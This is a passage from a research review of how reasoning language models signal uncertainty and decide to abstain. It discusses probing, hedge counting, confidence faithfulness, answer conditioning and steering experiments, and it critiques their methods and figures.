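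A harder objection is that the probe may only be detecting doubt the model has already written in the trace. Once a model has written that it doesn't know what ⊗ does, its hidden states retain that information, and a probe can detect it. Accuracy would then rise during the reasoning, as it did, because more traces would contain such a sentence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a related problem for probes on reasoning traces in general. A probe can track what the text is about to say, which may differ from what the model will conclude. The probes in Liu's study could therefore be detecting doubt that the model has written, is writing or is about to write. Showing that they detect more than this would require comparing them with a classifier given only the text of the trace, and Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

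### Information that nothing uses

Even if the probe detects something beyond the wording of the problem, the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts for ones from another image didn't change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the prediction, even though probes could recover little about the count. So an unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that a location is unimportant.

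Even when the information reaches the model's output scores, it may not change the model's choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample that can be adapted to abstention. A model might always give answering a score of 10, and give "I don't know" a score of 2 if the question is answerable and 5 if it isn't. Since it picks the higher score, it answers every time. A probe that reads the scores would still correctly classify every question as answerable or unanswerable, including the unanswerable ones that the model wrongly tries to answer.

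In the imaginary model, information about answerability reaches the decision but is outweighed there, whereas in the vision model, the count could be read from the final layer but had no effect on the prediction. The imaginary model needs only a lower threshold for abstaining, but a model that never passes the information on to the decision would have to learn to do so.

Liu and colleagues favour the first diagnosis. They hold that the tendency to abstain exists but is too weak to prevail, and their evidence is the models' confidence when they say "I don't know" at a stopping point. They define it as

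*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the model's most likely token at step *t* of an answer that is *n* tokens long. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, for example, *C* would be about 0.74.

Each model's average confidence in "I don't know" was between 85% and 95% in runs that ended in a correct abstention. It was 8 to 13 points lower in runs that ended in an invented answer, and 12 to 15 points lower in runs that circled. The models also said "I don't know" at fewer stops in both kinds of failed run. Liu and colleagues conclude that the decision process is biased towards answering.

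These figures are about equally consistent with another account. Perhaps the flaw was harder to detect in the problems the models failed on, so they had weaker evidence that anything was missing. Low confidence in "I don't know" would then accurately reflect that evidence, and the fault would lie partly in monitoring. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the signal may be too faint or the criterion too strict, and average confidence can't distinguish the two. Averaging over the whole phrase also makes a model look more committed to abstaining than it was, because the choice between abstaining and answering falls mostly on the first token or so. Once a model has written "I don't", the next word is nearly certain.

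A causal test would interfere with the signal itself. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, in which researchers erase the information that a probe has found and see whether behaviour changes. Here, one could erase the "unanswerable" direction in runs that end in a correct abstention. If the models stopped abstaining but kept their other abilities, that would be good evidence that they rely on that direction. One could also steer the models in that direction during the failed runs to see whether they abstain. Liu and colleagues did neither, instead using the probe to decide when to intervene and then intervening with text.

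### Cutting in with an instruction

Their method needs no further training of the model. As the model reasons, a program splits the trace into segments at clause boundaries and at words like "wait", and checks the probe's running average at the end of each segment. If the average passes a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP, the program adds an instruction to the trace. It tells the model that there are signs of missing information, that it must not make assumptions, and that it must output "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The program then immediately adds a marker that closes the reasoning, so the model has to respond without reasoning further.

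These are the results on the verified SUM problems, 284 of each kind.

| Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy on answerable problems before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
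| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while the number of answerable problems solved fell by at most about seven out of 284. The models also wrote a third to a half fewer tokens on the unanswerable problems. On UMWP, the gains in abstention were smaller, ranging from 7 points for Qwen3-8B to 30 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

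After the intervention, the models correctly explained what was wrong with the problem in 84% to 88% of their abstentions, compared with 85% to 92% before it, so they weren't just obeying an instruction to give up. The marking was lenient, because the language model that judged the explanations could accept partly complete ones, but it was equally lenient in both conditions.

When the probe classed a problem as unanswerable, Liu and colleagues also asked the model for an immediate answer, once just before adding the instruction and again just after. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered "I don't know" on 30% of the SUM questions before the instruction and 78% after. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 48% and 75%. The results from before the instruction may be the study's clearest evidence of the gap, because both models gave some other answer more than half the time even though the probe had already classed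 the problem as unanswerable.

It is less clear why the instruction works. The original prompt had already forbidden extra assumptions and told the models to say "I don't know" if information was missing. The intervention repeats this in stronger terms, late in the reasoning, and ends the reasoning there. It also adds a hint that this particular question may be flawed. The hint comes from a classifier that researchers trained on the correct labels, so it may give the model information that the model had not worked out for itself.

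Removing parts of the method separates some of these effects. When the alarm only ended the reasoning and added no instruction, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained more often (26.1%, up from 16.9%) but also invented more answers (33.4%, up from 27.8%). Stopping a model early evidently makes it commit to a response, which may well be a guess. When the alarm added the instruction but let the reasoning continue, its abstention rate reached 43.3%. Qwen3-8B reached 73.6% in that condition, almost as high as with the full method, so for this model the instruction accounted for nearly all of the effect.

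The probe determines when to intervene, and it worked better than most of the alternatives. When the program instead waited for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to output "I don't know" at a stop, abstention reached 53.1% and accuracy on answerable problems fell to 58.1%. With the probe, both figures were 60.9%. On UMWP, though, the simpler trigger gave Qwen3-8B a higher abstention rate than the probe (91.3% against 87.3%), but it reduced accuracy more.

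These comparisons lack a useful control in which the same instruction is added to every trace at a random point, whether or not the question is answerable. If the models then abstained on the unanswerable problems and still solved the answerable ones, they would be telling the two apart without the probe, and the main fault would be their threshold for abstaining. If they abstained on both, the probe would be telling the two apart. Accuracy hardly fell even though a probe with an AUROC of 0.88 must raise some false alarms, which hints at the first outcome. But Liu and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate, and some false alarms may have occurred on problems the model would have got wrong anyway.

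In either case, a program outside the model determines whether to act on the signal, and the model's weights stay the same. Liu and colleagues leave training for future work, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* has since compared their method with a model trained to stop once it detects that information is missing.

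## Whether words of doubt in a reasoning trace report real uncertainty

Kirichenko et al. and Gu et al. counted sentences in a trace such as "the problem may not give enough information" as signs that the model had recognised that information was missing. But such sentences may be just a stylistic habit the model learned in training.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models "lack metacognition entirely", and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", no internal signal of confidence lies behind the phrase. Their reason is that a model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one, and nothing in that procedure separates true continuations from false ones or lets the model suspend judgement.

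A model can abstain even though it must always produce a next token, because "I don't know" consists of tokens too. Measurements also suggest that models have some signal of uncertainty. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded how uncertain five small models were at each token, then summarised the rise and fall over each trace in 30 numbers. On school maths problems, a simple classifier given only these numbers predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81. On logic puzzles, it did little better than chance for two of the models. So a model's computation can carry information about likely errors, but the words "I'm not sure" may be unrelated to that information.

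The opposing view is that hedging follows the model's confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, argue that reasoning models adjust their confidence as they explore alternatives and backtrack. In their example, a distilled DeepSeek model would have given the same correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in its trace, but its stated confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact and fell when it considered Pericles instead.

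Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, point out that such a model might be able to judge its confidence only after writing out several possible answers, rather than by reading out a belief it already had. They call this self-sampling. If they are right, words of doubt are informative, but they don't report a state that existed before the model wrote them.

### How sure a step sounds and how sure the model is

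In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of traces with estimates of internal confidence. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and gave each step two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness, *D*, is how certain the wording sounds to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the examples that guide this judge, "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" rates 0.689 and "The answer is 100" rates 1. The other score is internal confidence, *C*. The faithfulness of the step is then

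*F* = 1 − |*D* − *C*|

and the faithfulness of a trace is the average over its steps.

*C* is the hard part because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Gani and colleagues used three estimators. One of them, DeepConf, averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. A high score means confidence, because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other four have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. Five tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give a score of 1.6, while one at 0.99 and four at 0.0025 give 4.8. Gani and colleagues divide the score by 8 and cap the result at 1, so these scores become 0.20 and 0.60.

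Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It uses hidden states to identify links between each step and the one before, and it carries confidence forward, so early uncertainty lowers the scores of later steps. Sampling consistency uses only text. The model continues the trace ten times from just before a step, and *C* is the share of continuations that agree with the original step.

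For example, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier legal holding. In its trace, it wrote that it was uncertain because it had no details of the prior case. Its final answer was a firm "No", which was correct. The trace's average decisiveness was 0.565.

| Estimator | Average *C* | *F* from the two averages | *F* averaged over steps |
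|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.839 | 0.747 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.880 | 0.685 | 0.615 |

With DeepConf, average decisiveness and average confidence differ by 0.111, so an *F* calculated from the averages would be 0.889. The reported score is lower because mismatches in opposite directions cancel in the averages but not in *F*. For example, if a trace has two steps, both with a confidence of 0.6, and their decisiveness is 0.9 and 0.3, the averages are equal. But each step is off by 0.3, so the trace scores 0.7.

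In the main experiment, Gani and colleagues ran QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1 on five datasets covering competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and inference from stories (MuSR). For each dataset, they averaged *F*, giving equal weight to every part of the confidence range the model used. Over the five datasets, the DeepSeek model averaged 0.78 with DeepConf, 0.77 with RCC and 0.66 with sampling consistency. QwQ-32B averaged 0.76, 0.73 and 0.67, in the same order.

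Gani and colleagues call this moderate faithfulness, but the scores could be that high even if the wording were unrelated to confidence. For example, if confidence always lay between 0.5 and 0.9, a model that wrote every step with a decisiveness of 0.7 would score at least 0.8. Correlation is a better test because a model can't score well on it by using the same tone throughout. Across steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 when confidence was measured with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling consistency. Across whole traces, it was 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with sampling consistency.

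The answer depends heavily on the estimator, and DeepConf, the one most favourable to the models, may overstate how well their words of doubt track uncertainty. A hedged sentence can usually continue in more ways than a flat assertion, so the wording itself may spread out the probabilities that DeepConf measures. Sampling consistency has a different weakness, which is that a model can score well by repeating the same mistake. On one MuSR question, QwQ-32B took the same three-step path to a wrong answer every time and scored a perfect 1.0, while the DeepSeek model took 147 steps to reach the right answer and scored 0.535.

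### Hesitation learned by imitation

The best evidence that words of doubt are a habit of style comes from the SuperGPQA results of two ordinary models and of versions of them that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces.

| Model | Decisiveness | *C* (RCC) | *C* (DeepConf) | Faithfulness (RCC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| The same, trained on traces | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
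| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, trained on traces | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

After training, both models expressed hesitation and corrected themselves far more often. Llama's internal confidence rose slightly on both measures. Qwen's rose on one and fell on the other, but by much less than its decisiveness fell. This is consistent with the models having copied R1's hesitant style without becoming correspondingly less certain.

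However, all three estimators measure how sure the model is of what to write next, which can differ from how sure it is of its answer. Suppose a model makes an algebra mistake and then writes "maybe I've made a mistake in the second line". If all ten continuations contain the same doubt, sampling consistency gives that step a confidence of 1. The hesitant wording doesn't match that confidence, so faithfulness is low, even though the doubt is stable and correct. A model that had learned from R1 when to doubt itself could therefore produce the same pattern in the table.

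How the study scores decisiveness also limits what it can show about abstention. The judge's instructions give the highest score to any statement that declines to answer, and one example rates "not enough information" at 1. This is reasonable for measuring tone, since the phrase is definite, but it means a low *D* does not identify the steps where a model noticed that something was missing.

Prompting the reasoning models hardly changed their average faithfulness, meaning how well their words matched their confidence, though it often improved their accuracy. One prompt asked the model to express uncertainty according to its own perception. Another told the model it was precisely aware of its internal uncertainty and supplied phrases with matching probabilities, such as "almost certain" for 0.92 and "about even" for 0.51. In earlier work on ordinary models, this second kind of prompt had improved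 faithfulness more consistently than the others. On AIME, the DeepSeek reasoning model went from 63% to 77% correct, while its faithfulness changed by no more than 0.01 on any estimator.

### What the words predict

Whatever the words have to do with internal confidence, they may still predict errors. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested this with a ratio of hedging to verifying:

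HVR = *h* / (*v* + 1)

*h* counts hedges such as "maybe", and *v* counts checking phrases such as "let me check". A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, and one with six hedges and five checking phrases scores 1. The idea is that checking may resolve a doubt, so hedging is more worrying when there is little checking. Pandey and colleagues compiled the word lists separately for each model from 90 traces, without using any information about which answers were right.

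The study applied the ratio to 5,455 responses from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to the right answer. The study's other figures imply an overall accuracy of about 80%, so traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. The absence of hedges was therefore much more informative than their presence. A rule that withheld every answer with a hedge in its trace would discard about three correct answers for each wrong one.

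The ratio separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the confidence the models stated when asked. Combining the two raised it to 0.79. This is good evidence that traces contain useful information, but the ratio may partly reflect the difficulty of the question. Hard questions produce longer traces with more room for hedges, and trace length alone reached 0.70.

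Three of the seven models also supplied only summaries of their reasoning, and their providers may have removed or added hedges when summarising. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven traces without hedges, and four of them led to a correct answer. The main result does not depend on the summaries, though, because hedge-free traces from the four models with full reasoning also led to correct answers about 96% of the time. All the questions had answers, so the finding may not apply to questions with missing information. The model that assumed there were 18 integers in Song and colleagues' altered problem showed no hesitation and was wrong.

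Doubt in final answers seems much less useful. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.56 for hedging in answers, and 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Some of its prompts left out what the question referred to, and only 27 of 471 attempts to answer them first stated an assumption or noted the missing context. The comparison with *SELFDOUBT* is loose because the models and questions differ, but the low AUROC is what one would expect if much of the doubt in the trace never reached the answer.

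Some words of doubt are also better evidence of uncertainty than others. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), "wait" accompanied expressions of uncertainty most often, in 73% of cases, compared with 33% for "maybe". But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences opened with "wait" about as often after a model had settled on its answer as before, so "wait" alone doesn't show that the model is still undecided.

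### A reader that sees only the trace

Podolak and Verma looked for the source of a model's stated confidence by changing how long it could reason. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1. When it answered without reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. On factual questions, the confidence became more informative even though accuracy did not improve, so better answers can't be the whole explanation.

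Podolak and Verma then gave the trace to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict DeepSeek's answer and confidence. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's confidence detected DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty, and that its confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down.

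The reader test is better evidence that traces are informative than it is for that conclusion. The reader spotted errors about as well as DeepSeek did, but their confidence scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57. The reader may have drawn on its own knowledge of the questions. Podolak and Verma also sampled ten short answers per question, without reasoning, and measured how much their meanings varied. This variation predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The model's uncertainty was therefore present in its distribution of answers before it reasoned, even though it could not express that uncertainty as a number.

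Yoon and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the words themselves. They took a similar DeepSeek model's traces on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, had GPT-4.1 remove particular elements, and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Trace | Calibration error | AUROC |
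|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Words of doubt removed | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing phrases like "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning trace made the model overconfident. But its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better than before, partly because it now used almost only two levels, 95% and 65%. Removing the alternatives it had considered did more damage. The hedges seem to help set the level of stated confidence, while the surrounding reasoning seems to carry more of the information about which answers are wrong.

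### When more reasoning makes wrong answers look surer

In the same study, Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The printed scores for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical on every dataset, probably because of a copying error, so six of those comparisons are doubtful, though the overall pattern would hold without them. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they imitated examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

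These results seem hard to reconcile with the Llama and Qwen models that copied R1's hesitation, but the two studies measured different things. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level at the end and compared it with accuracy, whereas Gani and colleagues compared the tone of each step with estimates of internal confidence. A model could hedge indiscriminately while reasoning and still give a final confidence level that roughly matches its accuracy.

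Average calibration can also improve while calibration gets worse on the questions a model consistently gets wrong. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Calibration generally improved where extra reasoning improved accuracy. But on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since every answer in this group is wrong, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers when they reasoned for longer.

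This group over-represents questions on which reasoning can't help, so the increase isn't representative of errors in general. Still, these are the questions on which a model most needs to hold back. Mei and colleagues also gave the trace to a fresh copy of the model and told it to find flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

### How an answer becomes certain by repetition

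Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found one way doubt can disappear between the trace and the answer. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In one example, a model misreads a length in an image as 3 inches instead of 2. The probability of "3" rises as the trace converges on it, and ends higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

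This happens because each token depends on the text before it. For example, a model might reach 3 inches in four out of ten attempts. Once it has written "so the length is 3 inches" in its trace, "3" may have a probability of 0.99 as the final answer, because almost any other number would contradict that sentence. The 0.99 measures agreement with the trace, so the token probabilities no longer show that the model would have reached other answers in six of the ten attempts. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning.

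They tested the explanation by editing traces from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions that need outside knowledge as well as an image. They hid every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored the confidence estimates with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 if the ranking is perfect.

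| Condition | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning, with mentions of the answer hidden | 0.475 |
| Reasoning, with random tokens hidden | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost information, while hiding the same number of random tokens restored little. Trace length doesn't explain the inflated confidence either, since longer traces tended to have lower confidence. On maths questions with images, however, hiding random tokens did considerable harm, so the editing itself may damage traces in which every step matters.

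Agreement among complete, separately generated answers mostly remained reliable, because each attempt could reach a different conclusion. Its rejection ratio on the maths questions rose from 0.345 to 0.684 when the model reasoned, although it fell on a pet-breed identification task. Gani and colleagues instead sample continuations of an existing trace, so every sample starts with the conclusions already in it and is much less free to reach a different one.

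Because of this mechanism, a rule that abstains when the answer's tokens are improbable would seldom trigger after a long trace, even if the model had written serious doubts in that trace. Welch and colleagues tested only vision-language models. Text-only models also condition each token on the tokens before it, so the effect probably occurs there too, but its size could differ.

### How to tell a report from a habit

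The evidence so far suggests that reasoning traces contain information about likely errors, but that many individual words of doubt contain very little. The evidence on whether these words report uncertainty the model already had is much weaker. Several experiments could help settle these questions.

Running a model many times on the same question would control for difficulty. If the runs with more hedging were wrong more often, the hedges would reflect something about that particular attempt. If hedging varied only between questions, a habit of writing cautiously about hard-looking questions would be enough to explain the *SELFDOUBT* result.

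Another test would change the internal signal and check whether the model's words change with it. Researchers could find a direction in the hidden states that predicts errors, then steer the model along it on questions it normally answers without hesitation. If the model began to hedge and consider other answers, this would show that its words depend on that signal. If it only wrote "wait" more often, the direction might encode only a style of writing. Under the self-sampling account, by contrast, a probe should detect little uncertainty until the model has written out some alternatives.

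AbstentionBench showed that traces often contain expressions of doubt about answerable questions too, so counting hedges can't establish that a model has noticed a missing fact. Researchers could instead check what the doubt is about by giving the model the ladder problem with and without the ladder's length. A habit of hesitation would put "wait" and "maybe" into both traces, but if the model named the length as missing only when it had been left out, habit would not explain that.

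## When confidence does decide whether a model answers

Language models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer, at least when they have a clear way to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then gave it the option of abstaining. They also altered one model's hidden states to see whether this changed how often it abstained. Finally, they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

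The four models in the main analysis were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Next 80B and DeepSeek-V3. None of them wrote a reasoning trace in these tests.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

The 1,000 test questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and three wrong ones. For a question about who received a particular engineering award in 2010, the wrong answers include both another scientist and the Golden Gate.

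In the first phase, the models had to reply with a number from 1 to 4. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the number it chose. These probabilities were much too high at first, so the researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the underlying scores by a constant. For example, if two options have scores of 8 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.98. Dividing both scores by 4 lowers that to 0.73. The researchers fitted the constant for each model on another 1,000 questions, so that confidence would match accuracy as closely as possible.

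The models did not yet have an option to abstain, so this confidence could not simply reflect a decision to do so.

### The confidence at which a model stops answering

In the second phase, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct answer.

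| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstention | Accuracy of answers given | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on the questions answered is calculated here from the shares of right and wrong responses. For Gemma and Qwen, the study reports slightly higher figures that don't match those shares.

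To find out what determined these choices, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × *C* + β_D × *D*)

*C* is the model's confidence from the first phase. *D* is how easy the question is, measured by the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. As in the probe formula, σ turns the sum into a probability, and the β values are weights fitted to the data. If β_C is negative, higher confidence makes abstention less likely.

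A model is equally likely to answer or abstain when P(abstain) is 0.5, which happens when the sum in brackets is zero. Solving for *C* gives

*C*₅₀ = −(β₀ + β_D × *D*) / β_C

This is the model's implicit threshold, the counterpart of Koriat and Goldsmith's criterion. Unlike a strict criterion, it allows a gradual change from abstaining to answering. The change is more gradual when β_C is closer to zero.

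In an invented example that leaves out difficulty, β₀ is 3 and β_C is −5, so the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. At a confidence of 0.8 the sum is −1, so the model abstains 27% of the time, and at 0.4 it abstains 73% of the time. If β₀ falls to 2, the threshold drops to 0.4. At a confidence of 0.6, the model then abstains 27% of the time, down from 50%, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

The fitted confidence thresholds were 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. Kumaran and colleagues report 77% for GPT-4o, but that figure applies only to their fullest statistical model, which has several extra predictors. The weights printed in the paper give a threshold of about 56% for confidence alone.

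Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than did the question's difficulty, its subject matter and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text on Wikipedia. In a statistical model combining these predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other. However, the control for subject matter and wording was weak, because it captured only 23% of the variation in the numerical representations of the questions.

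Confidence was the best of these predictors, but it explained little of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect, confidence alone scored 0.106 and all the predictors together scored 0.139. The two studies used different measures, but GPT-4o's decisions clearly followed its confidence much less closely than did those of the people in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment.

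Kumaran and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, and about 40 abstentions are too few to model well. Llama rarely abstained despite having the same option to abstain and the same warning as the other models, so it might have been the best example of confidence failing to affect behaviour. The study's conclusion that confidence predicted abstention in every model covers only the models that abstained often enough to analyse.

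### Changing the signal inside the model

A correlation can't show whether confidence causes abstention, so the third phase used steering. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma because they needed access to the hidden states. They started with questions Gemma had answered correctly and, for each one, subtracted the probability of abstaining from the probability of the most probable answer option. They then picked 25 questions with a large difference and 25 with a small one, balanced so that neither group favoured a particular option number.

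To compute the steering vector, the researchers averaged each group's hidden states at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the second group's average from the first's. They scaled this vector to 3% of the typical size of the hidden states, then added or subtracted between half and twice that amount while Gemma processed 500 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The answers Gemma gave were 59.2% accurate at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% accurate at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if steering towards high confidence led it to attempt questions it had been less sure of.

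Steering might have worked by making Gemma more confident, so that more answers passed an unchanged threshold, or by changing the policy, so that Gemma was more likely to answer at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They measured the change in confidence as the change in the probability of the best real option minus the change in the probability of abstaining. To measure the change in policy, they fitted curves relating confidence to abstention with and without steering, and took the gap between the curves at each question's level of confidence.

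The total effect of steering was −0.82 in log-odds. The effect through confidence was −0.55 (67% of the total), the effect through the change of policy was −0.22 (26%), and the effect through neither was −0.32. These add up to more than the total because effects don't sum exactly in a logistic model, so the percentages are better read as relative sizes than as shares of a whole.

The 67% is also less informative than it looks, because the confidence variable includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma picks the most probable of the five options, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the best real option. The confidence variable measures the change in the difference between those two probabilities, so it was almost certain to explain the outcome.

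Suppose, for illustration, that Gemma assigns a probability of 0.40 to its best real option, 0.35 to the other three combined, and 0.25 to abstaining. If steering lowers abstaining to 0.10 and the real options gain in proportion, the best one rises to 0.48. The analysis records a shift of 0.23 towards confidence. But the best option still holds 53% of the probability assigned to real options, so Gemma's confidence in that option relative to the others has not increased.

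The steering vector has the same ambiguity, since the researchers used the same difference to choose the questions they built it from. The experiment is good evidence that some direction in Gemma's hidden states controls abstention, but that direction may represent readiness to answer more than confidence in the answer. A cleaner test would build the vector from a task with no option to abstain.

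Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question without being told that it could later withdraw the answer. Kumaran took a direction related to stated confidence from the model's hidden states at that point, and steering along it changed how often the model later abstained. A probe on the same states predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The state behind the decision had therefore formed before the model was given the option to abstain.

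*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) provides similar evidence from another family of models. It identifies directions linked to uncertainty over the options in ordinary multiple-choice questions, then tests them when the model states its confidence or chooses whether to delegate a question. The directions generalized to both tasks and to other datasets, and steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect. This suggests that the directions can influence the decision, but that the model can probably also use other information.

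If a close relative of the omitted Llama 3.1 70B has uncertainty signals that can affect its decisions, the older model may have had them too, with a very low threshold for answering. Only a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 could confirm this.

### Telling a model where to set its threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to estimate privately how likely they were to be right, and to answer only if the estimate was above a given threshold. Otherwise, the models were to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

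Adding the instructed threshold, *T*, to the logistic model makes it possible to calculate the instruction at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out difficulty, and with confidence in per cent, this is

*T*₅₀ = scale × *C* + shift

A model that follows the instruction exactly has a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. If it is 80% confident, it answers when the threshold is below 80% and abstains when the threshold is higher.

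| Model | Scale | Shift | *T*₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |

GPT-4o abstained much more readily than its instructions called for. If it is 80% confident and the prompt tells it to answer when it is more than 70% confident, it should answer, but the fitted model predicts a 68% chance that it will abstain. At the same confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increases the predicted abstention rate only from 53% to 80%, whereas following the instructions exactly would raise it from 0% to 100%.

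In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. With four options, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a well-calibrated model that followed the instruction would never have abstained.

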